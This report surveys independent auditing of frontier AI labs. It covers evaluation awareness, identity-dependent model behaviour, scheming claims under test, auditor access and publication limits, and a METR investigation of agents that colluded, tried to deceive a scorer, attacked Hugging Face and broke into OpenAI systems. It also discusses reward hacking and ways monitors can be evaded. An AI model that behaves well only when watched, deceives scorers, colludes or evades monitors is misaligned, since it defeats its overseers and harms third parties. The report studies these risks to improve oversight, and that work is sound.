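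According to Apollo Research (2026), a model that can deceive people and recognise a test could appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently afterwards. Sometimes a model mentions the test in its written reasoning, where an auditor can see it. If it doesn't, the auditor may need access to the model's internals. With that access, researchers can alter the internal activity associated with recognising a test and check whether the model behaves worse. Testers have used this technique on Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

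Evaluation awareness also affects how auditors should interpret a favourable result. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, in July 2026 Apollo did not find evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. This is a relative finding and does not establish that the model is safe. It would provide little reassurance if all the models had recognised the tests and behaved well for that reason.

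### Models that respond to the person asking

In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported in *User awareness in frontier models* that models respond differently to particular people. They created 280 user identities in four groups of 70. The first group were well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers. The second had the same employers but made-up names, to separate the effect of fame from that of the employer. The third were celebrities from outside AI, and the fourth, the baseline, were ordinary Americans.

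The researchers told Anthropic's models who the user was in the way that its coding tool, Claude Code, might do so, through an email address, a folder name and a memory file. They then gave the models four tasks that had nothing to do with the user's identity:

- to choose an action in an ethical dilemma and say how confident they were that they would really take it;
- to estimate their chance of solving a hard problem;
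- to grade an AI assistant's answer from 1 to 10;
- to respond to requests that were close to harmful.

There were 100 items for each set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 the rest.

On average, the changes were small. With well-known people in AI, Sonnet 5 was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard problems. Sonnet 4.6 gave grades 0.11 points lower. The models refused borderline requests about as often as for anyone else.

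A few individuals produced much larger changes. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in the ethical dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the results for ordinary users. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. For the linguist Emily Bender, the model's suspicion rose by 14 points. Safety researchers were only 23 of the 280 identities, but eight of the ten with the largest total effect.

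Zhong and colleagues then repeated the dilemmas and grading on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with ordinary users and with made-up Anthropic employees. Of the 24 models, 22 expressed less confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16 of them. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases, and GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, in 64%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, mentioning it in 63%.

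None of this shows that models hide dangerous behaviour from auditors. The researchers call the effects "not obviously harmful" in the situations they tested, and most of their measures cover what models said about themselves rather than what they did. They also chose Askell for the larger comparison because her effect had been among the strongest. When they ran all 280 identities on another model, GLM-5.2, she ranked 45th. But in an audit of a 99% claim, a shift of one percentage point can double the miss rate, so an auditor from a well-known safety organisation should probably not run all her tests under her own name. She could repeat them under several identities, including ordinary ones, and compare the results.

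Some auditors would rather watch models in real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking" (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, objects that random samples of real use do not let anyone anticipate new problems. His objection is strong for rare and severe harms, which auditors want to find before they happen. The auditor of the monitor needs both real logs to see what ordinary agents do and staged cases to test for behavior they have not shown yet.

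### Four ways to examine the wrong thing

An auditor can be right about everything she tested and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means mistaking a part, or a simplified version, for the whole. They describe four ways this happens.

An auditor may examine an unrepresentative system. A developer runs many systems at once, including unreleased research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If the auditor tests the monitor only on the agents that customers use, she may never learn of an unmonitored internal agent that edits the company's training code. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use.

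A correct finding can also go out of date. The developer might give the model a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. The auditor's 299 clean trials would then be evidence about a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change.

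Actions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. One agent might read a password, another copy it into a settings file and a third publish the file. A monitor that checks each action separately could approve all three. Safeguards can also share a weakness. Suppose a monitor and a second filter each miss 1% of unauthorised actions. The developer may multiply the two figures and claim that only one unauthorised action in 10,000 gets past both, but this assumes that their misses are independent. If both miss the same disguised actions, 1% still get through.

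Finally, an auditor may check security at the wrong boundary. A developer can protect its public service well but leave the weights, or the computers on which it trains models, less protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the monitor. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

To avoid these errors, they want a lead auditor to examine the company's models and systems, computing hardware, and decision-making together. Examining the hardware is useful partly because it provides a check on the rest. If a developer's chips have done a fifth more work than its list of training runs and agent runs can explain, either the company does not know what some of its computers are doing or someone has left runs off the list.

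### Apollo's method of testing claims

An auditor examining a whole company needs a way to decide where to start. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), starts with the claims a developer must be able to make. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer might argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) turns this approach into a method for outsiders, who try to verify or falsify the developer's claims one by one.

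Apollo is about to try the method at OpenAI. A team of six will work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), under a contract that limits their access and what they may publish. They will look for subversion, which they define as a model's attempt to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of the four claims under test. In slightly plainer words, they are:

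1. Training gave the models no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the training claim, Apollo Research favours what it calls a training-run assessment, which examines intermediate versions of a model, the tasks it practised on, the signals that rewarded it and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a coding exercise gives full marks whenever a program passes its tests, and the model learns to rewrite the tests. The exercise has rewarded cheating, and someone who saw only the finished model might never find out why it cheats. The second claim depends on elicitation and on whether the model recognises the tests. The third requires a search of internal logs.

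The third claim also depends on the fourth. One recorded attempt would disprove the statement that no model has attempted subversion, but an empty record proves little unless an attempt would have left a trace. Transluce's results are a reason for caution, because the newest models changed their behaviour in response to a user's identity without mentioning it in their reasoning. The changes were mild and unrelated to subversion, but they show that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that affects its behaviour.

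The wording of the second claim has also changed. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published six weeks before the pilot was announced, required tests to suggest that the model has no *propensity* for subversion. OpenAI's version is only that the tests do not elicit subversion. The newer claim is easier to check because it reports a result rather than drawing a conclusion about the model. But readers mostly want to know about the model, and Apollo will still have to argue from the test results to a conclusion about its propensity.

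An auditor who tests stated claims may also overlook dangers that no claim mentions. Other work planned at OpenAI partly covers this gap. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Even together, these projects could not certify that OpenAI's models are safe. The AI Security Institute has said that the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify any system as safe.

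### Which skills an audit needs, and who has them

Few people could carry out all the steps of the monitor audit alone, because they require skills from at least five professions, which have rarely had to work together.

| Skill | Its use in the monitor audit | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning evaluation | Getting agents to evade the monitor as well as they can, and noticing when they recognise a test | AI developers, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, the AI Security Institute |
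| Security | Finding ways around the monitor, and deciding which actions could lead to theft or sabotage | Security-testing firms, intelligence agencies, developers' security teams |
| Statistics and experimental design | Setting the number of trials, choosing controls and checking that trials are independent | Universities, medical research, official statistics |
| Knowledge of a field such as biology | Judging how much harm a missed action could do, for example when agents help with work on viruses | University and government laboratories |
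| Organisational audit | Comparing written procedures with practice, and finding out who responds to alerts | Accounting and certification firms |

Avani Desai argues that audits need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, though Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and so has an interest in the matter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. This seems right. A machine-learning researcher may measure the monitor's miss rate accurately but never ask who is on duty at weekends. An accountant would probably ask that, but might mistakenly accept a perfect score on 100 trials as proof that the monitor's catch rate is 99%.

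Interviewing is one of the less obvious skills an auditor needs. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that a company's employees "help you find your blind spots". For example, an engineer might mention that the monitor stops reading logs when the system is overloaded, which an auditor might not think to look for in a test report. Chiodo also says that auditors primarily need access to people, because an auditor who receives a million documents gets no more done than one who receives none.

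He also told Krywko that every role among the developers needs a counterpart among the auditors, or nobody can audit that role. This has some merit, because someone who has never designed training rewards may not see that a reward encourages cheating, and someone who has never run a large logging system may not know that such systems can lose records. Brundage and colleagues prefer either a lead auditor who brings in subcontractors with different skills as needed, or a consortium of organisations.

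Chiodo's rule is more useful as a checklist than as a literal requirement. The lead auditor could list every role that affects the monitor, name the person on her team who understands each one, and state in her report which roles nobody could examine. Taken literally, the rule requires too much, because checking work usually takes less effort than producing it, and one security specialist can examine what several teams have built. A copy of the development team might also share its assumptions, and it would include nobody whose job is to doubt what people say.

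Mixed teams can fail too, because each specialist may assume that somebody else has checked the gap between them. The statistician may assume that the security specialist has confirmed which agents the monitor covers, while the security specialist considers coverage part of the statistics. The lead auditor therefore has to understand every part well enough to notice when two findings don't fit together. Because there are so few specialists, a mixed team with such a lead looks like the better choice, but people who can lead one are probably even rarer than the specialists.

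Krywko reports that finding enough qualified people is a problem, but doesn't estimate how many there are. The pilot at OpenAI gives some idea of how many an auditing system would need. It took six people four months to audit one kind of risk at one company. Keeping a team of that size at each of six developers all year would take 36 people, about a third of the technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover three other broad categories of risk as well: deliberate misuse, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

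Developers compete with auditors for the same people. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire specialises in analysing what happens inside models, a skill few organisations have. The sale would have made it part of a company it was supposed to assess.

AI can do some of the reading. Zhong and colleagues had a small GPT model search the reasoning from about 14,000 trials for signs that Claude had recognised a test or a user. The same search would have taken a few researchers weeks. But an AI reader can miss things too, so before relying on it an auditor would have to plant examples and count how many it finds, as she did with the monitor.

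## How much must auditors be allowed to see and publish?

Even the best mixed team can draw conclusions only from what the developer lets it see, so developers and auditors negotiate access before the work begins. They also negotiate what the auditors may publish, because people outside the company can't learn from findings it keeps private.

### What each kind of access supports

An auditor with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. She can put an upper limit on how often the monitor misses the kinds of action she stages, but she learns little about why it catches them, so she can say little about how it would handle other kinds.

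Gray-box access adds some of the system's internals. Suppose the monitor gives every action a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and raises an alert at 0.50. Two versions both catch all 299 staged actions, but one scores them around 0.95 and the other around 0.52. Only an auditor who can see the scores can tell the versions apart and realise that a slightly better disguise would probably get past the second. When she is testing the agents themselves, the most useful gray-box material is often the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

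White-box access covers all of the internals, including the weights. It lets the auditor compute gradients, which estimate how much the monitor's score would change if she slightly altered each part of the input. If she has 1,000 ways to reword a command, she can use a gradient to rank them all roughly in one calculation and then try the most promising dozen, whereas a black-box tester would have to try them one at a time. She can also fine-tune the model (train it further) to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer trained away comes back easily, and study its activations, the numbers that pass through it as it works. Failing to evade the monitor with all these tools is much better evidence of its strength than failing by guesswork.

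Even with complete white-box access to a model, the auditor could know almost nothing about how the company uses it. To find out which agents the monitor covers, for example, she needs configuration files, records and people who know the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access, and includes in it the developer's code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

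### The evidence for deeper access

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, auditors of the leading systems worked mostly by giving a model inputs and studying its outputs. They argue that white-box access, which lets auditors inspect the model's internals, allows stronger attacks and better explanations of its behaviour. Outside-the-box access, to information such as documentation and training data, helps auditors examine how the developer built the model and aim their tests at likely weaknesses. They also ask auditors to state what access they had, because finding no problems is much weaker evidence of safety when the auditor could only query the model. They base their argument on what various technical methods can do, and did not compare auditors who had different access to the same model.

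Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a comparison in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. It concerned reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a set of separate habits.

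Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the training data, tried to provoke behaviour that would reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This result is consistent with the case for deeper access, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The data may have been unusually helpful because it described the flaws that the model was exploiting. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, there might be no such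 documents to find.

Because the teams examined only one trained model, which had a planted objective, researchers also cannot estimate from the results how often auditors would miss other objectives or wrongly flag a harmless model. To do so, they would need many models, some with planted objectives and some without, and would have to assign levels of access at random.

Later work has strengthened the case for deeper access when auditors need to detect models that behave better because they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's institute AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed its thoughts about being tested, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A black-box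 tester, who sees only the unedited model's outputs, would have reported the 13.2% rate and could not have discovered the gap. Edited reasoning is artificial, though, so 24.2% may not be the rate in real use either.

Anthropic found something similar in Mythos Preview by looking at its internal activations. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but its activations showed signs of recognising a test in 6.5%. The second figure depends on how accurately the researchers' detectors read those activations, which an auditor would also have to check.

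Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators of deception need access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, activations and versions of the model with weaker safeguards. Apollo does such evaluations for a living, so it would benefit from that recommendation. But it also proposes a parity rule that is hard to object to. Under it, an outsider checking a developer's conclusion should have access equivalent to what the developer used to reach it, unless the developer can show that such access is unnecessary.

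### Four levels of assurance

Casper had asked auditors to state what access they had. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues including Casper, builds on that request by proposing four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would let readers see quickly how far to trust an audit's conclusion. The lowest level is an examination of one system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that would withstand an attempt by the company to deceive the auditor.

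| Level | Access and methods | What the auditor can vouch for | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended now as a baseline for frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
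| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted, across its systems and procedures | The full range of relevant risks, with high confidence | Not yet feasible; recommended for research and early pilots |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible; pilots to follow those of AAL-3 |

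In the monitor audit, an auditor at the lowest level might accept the developer's list of agent runs and test the monitor on a sample of them. At AAL-2, she might also compare the list with computing records and ask staff about any differences. At AAL-4, she would need to be able to tell whether the list was complete even if the developer had tried to hide some runs and had altered the computing records to match. Brundage and colleagues judge that neither the technology nor the organisations for this exist yet. For now, then, a favourable audit of a frontier developer depends a good deal on the developer's honesty.

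### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of what auditors want. They worry that evaluators working inside the company could take its secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Auditors and developers hire from the same small group of specialists, so an auditor who reads one company's training code this year may work for a competitor next year.

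Evaluators can also have weaker security than the companies they examine. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible computers. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but attackers who fail to break into a developer might well try its auditor next. Privacy is another reason for limits. Agent logs can contain customers' medical questions or business plans, and internal messages contain legal advice and personal remarks by people who never agreed to an audit.

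Trade secrets are the hardest case, because the same fact can be valuable to a rival and essential to an auditor. Suppose a developer designs a model to do more of its reasoning in numbers that people cannot read and less in written text. Competitors would like to know how the design works, but an auditor would need to know, because a monitor that reads the written text might now miss most of the model's reasoning. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that such overlaps have led to disputes and redactions, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

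Most of these dangers arise when information leaves the building, but a company can let auditors read it without taking it away. METR and Redwood Research tried one way of doing this in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. According to CNA, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises.

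Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Casper and colleagues propose an interface through which auditors could run white-box methods without holding the weights. An auditor would submit a gradient calculation and receive the result. Apollo Research expects sensitive tests to take place in isolated computing environments but leaves the technical details to future research.

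Auditors can also take steps to protect secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organisation, so that a leak by one person exposes only what that person knew. Brundage and colleagues point out that other businesses routinely share their secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security firms they hire to try to break into their systems.

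These protections make the auditor's work harder. Her escort can hear what an engineer tells her, a company laptop may not run her tools, and reading on site takes days she could spend on tests. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse documents too sensitive to share. That might work for customer conversations, for example, but the auditor would have to use planted examples to check that the summary left out nothing important. If the developer's model wrote the summary, she would be relying on the kind of system she had come to examine.

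### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would be free to publish their findings, except that Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. It could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised "employee-like access" too. NDTV reports that in the following weeks both companies sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

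Anthropic then moved closer to its pledge in October, when it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the risks of misaligned AI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

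METR, the only evaluator with such terms, is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader terms after the review.

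OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate model versions. What each assessor receives depends on its task. Apollo's terms are the best documented. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes access to training results, with the model's reasoning and the rewards it received, but only for the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the material might make it look bad.

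| Developer and evaluator | Length of stay | Systems and records | Staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | No end date reported | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Anthropic encourages them to speak as they would to colleagues | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four months | Code, data, training results and intermediate models, within the agreed scope | OpenAI selects them; Apollo may suggest names | Two reports, with redactions; information from staff needs confirmation |
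| OpenAI and METR | Not reported | Intermediate models, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not reported | Model internals during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Will publish findings as the work progresses |

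METR's October proposals offer a standard for comparison, though METR is itself an evaluator. For an alignment assessment, which looks for ways a model might act against its developer's intentions, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones adds that this includes training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

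Anthropic's terms for METR come close to this. The main gap is architecture, which can affect risk as described above. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment at OpenAI would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Apollo is allowed to tell readers which questions it could not answer, which meets the request for openness, but its terms for talking with OpenAI's staff fall well short of private interviews.

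Critics immediately objected that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, and praises its choice of partners, but says the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since the main readers of its findings are OpenAI's own researchers.

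OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, describes the access as deep and says it covers the tools and models that matter most for the claims under test. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. These replies are reasonable for a pilot, since a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, for example, may not need the whole company's messages. But anyone who defends narrow access because the questions are narrow also concedes that the assessors are not in the position of employees, and the narrower the question, the less we learn about the company as a whole.

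More time would help even where access is already good. According to Mother Jones, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in at first had two days on site, and six in the end. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR's team at Anthropic will face a similar problem on a larger scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people with employee-level access will have as much to read as employees do and will spend most of their capacity keeping up. That seems likely if they try to cover everything, so they have good reason to choose a few questions and say which ones they left out.

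### Access to people

The volume of material is also why Maurice Chiodo gives people priority over documents. He told Krywko that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, which is too strong if taken literally. The successful teams in the hidden-objective experiment worked from a model and its data, with no guidance from anyone who had trained it. But they had only one model and one fairly well-defined question to investigate. An auditor of a whole company first has to find out which questions to investigate, and an engineer with long experience of the monitor may be able to tell her quickly.

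It therefore matters who picks the engineer. A developer that chooses whom an auditor may meet can leave out employees who are unhappy with the monitor, or overlook the night-shift worker who clears its alerts. Apollo may suggest names, and OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that all assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but does less for an employee who wants to come forward. If someone outside the list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee cannot raise a concern without the company knowing.

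OpenAI has a legitimate interest in such a rule. An employee could reveal a colleague's medical leave, a customer's secrets or an unrelated product, and the disclosure couldn't be undone. Giving assessors access to Slack would create the same risk on a much larger scale. A workable compromise might be to let assessors search messages about the systems they are examining, excluding personal and legal channels, and to let employees speak to them in private, with the usual limits on publication still in place.

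Much can depend on the rules for contact between a company's employees and outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni was the first author of the 2024 paper on safety cases for scheming that led to Apollo's current method. CNBC (2026) quotes him as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

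OpenAI disputed this account. It said that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its work and that it was completing contracts with outside assessors, which it announced the following month.

The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. The two accounts may describe the same acts, because an employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission has both communicated with an evaluator and mishandled company information. If so, whether the dismissals were justified depends on what the documents or messages contained and what the employees had permission to share, and CNBC reports neither. Either way, other employees who cannot tell which conversations with an assessor are safe will probably avoid them, and the assessor will not know what she has missed. OpenAI could reduce their fear of such conversations by publishing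 a clear rule on what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

### What auditors may publish

A developer can limit an auditor's report in several ways, some much more harmful than others. The least harmful is to remove some of the evidence but leave the conclusion and a note that evidence was removed. Readers then have to trust the auditor on that point, but they know they are doing so. Forbidding the auditor to mention the removal is worse, because readers will assume the report is complete. A veto over the whole report is the most harmful.

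Early arrangements gave developers much of this control. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. After the summer pilot at OpenAI, the company received a full 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, though they said they expected more openness in future.

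The autumn agreements are better in this respect. METR can challenge Anthropic's redactions in public without revealing the redacted text. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI may still remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. In the monitor audit, the public might learn that the auditor considers the 99% claim false, but not which actions got through, which seems acceptable.

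For its lowest tier of review, Anthropic keeps the power to veto publication. Suppose ten evaluators carry out narrow reviews, eight are favourable, and the company withholds permission to publish the other two. The public would see eight honest reviews, all favourable, and would be misled just as if a developer had reported only its perfect batches. The terms allow this, though nothing suggests that Anthropic has done it, and SecureBio has already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report. Announcing every review when it begins would let outsiders notice if one was never published.

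Under a further, unusual condition of its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If an engineer mentioned that the monitor stops reading logs when the system is overloaded, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or overload a test copy of the system and see what happens. If OpenAI declined and no test copy was available, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused its request for an attestation and how the refusal limited its conclusions.

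The condition has some justification, since employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes have grudges, and a careful auditor would look for a second source anyway. But it lets the company decide whether to confirm the facts that are hardest to verify in any other way. A refusal would also be hard to interpret, because the claim might be false, true but secret, or true and embarrassing to OpenAI. Apollo could make its report more informative by publishing how many requests it made, how many OpenAI refused, and which claims they concerned.

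Chiodo rejects even the milder terms. He told Krywko that a developer which reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Edwards's warning is more persuasive. Nobody should publish instructions for evading a safety monitor, so an audit with no redactions would be reckless or would have to avoid the most important material. But it is often unclear whether disclosing something would create a security risk or only embarrass the developer, and under the current terms the developer decides first.

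Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which the public receives a summary or redacted version and the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator receive the full report. A regulator who can compare the two versions can tell whether the company removed a method of attack or just a bad result. The same arrangement would suit investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Much of that material could never be public, so someone other than the developer and its chosen investigator would have to read the full account and be free to object to the published version.

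## What have expert outsiders found when they were let in?

METR published that proposal on 28 July 2026, and the next day it agreed with OpenAI to carry out a much smaller investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

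### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack grew out of a test in which OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and bring back a secret string of text as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack.

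The investigators could read those messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers to the exercises. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way, so many agents faced an impossible task. Some worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking in, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they put enormous effort into finding ways to deceive it.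 As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the strings.

The agents' motive affects the remedy. If they had been trying to get the answers, OpenAI might have needed only to guard those answers better. When agents try to satisfy an imagined examiner, the company has reason to remove impossible tasks and find out whether training has rewarded passing tests by any means. The investigators could not examine the training because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it, along with the company's safeguards, its planned fixes and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR acknowledges in The Decoder that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

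The investigators also had to check whether OpenAI had given them the right transcripts. At first they had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Selecting transcripts this way can make attackers look more typical than they were. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor could test a developer's list of agent runs in the same way, by picking actions from a separate record and checking whether the list includes the agent that took each one.

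The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name for an agent, usually one that was organising much of the work. If they had left after the two days originally planned, they might well have misunderstood who was coordinating whom.

The investigators delegated some of their analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an agent summarised a deceptive code submission without making clear that it was malicious. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol,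 and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the conclusion about motive, which depends on reasoning that AI agents helped to select and summarise.

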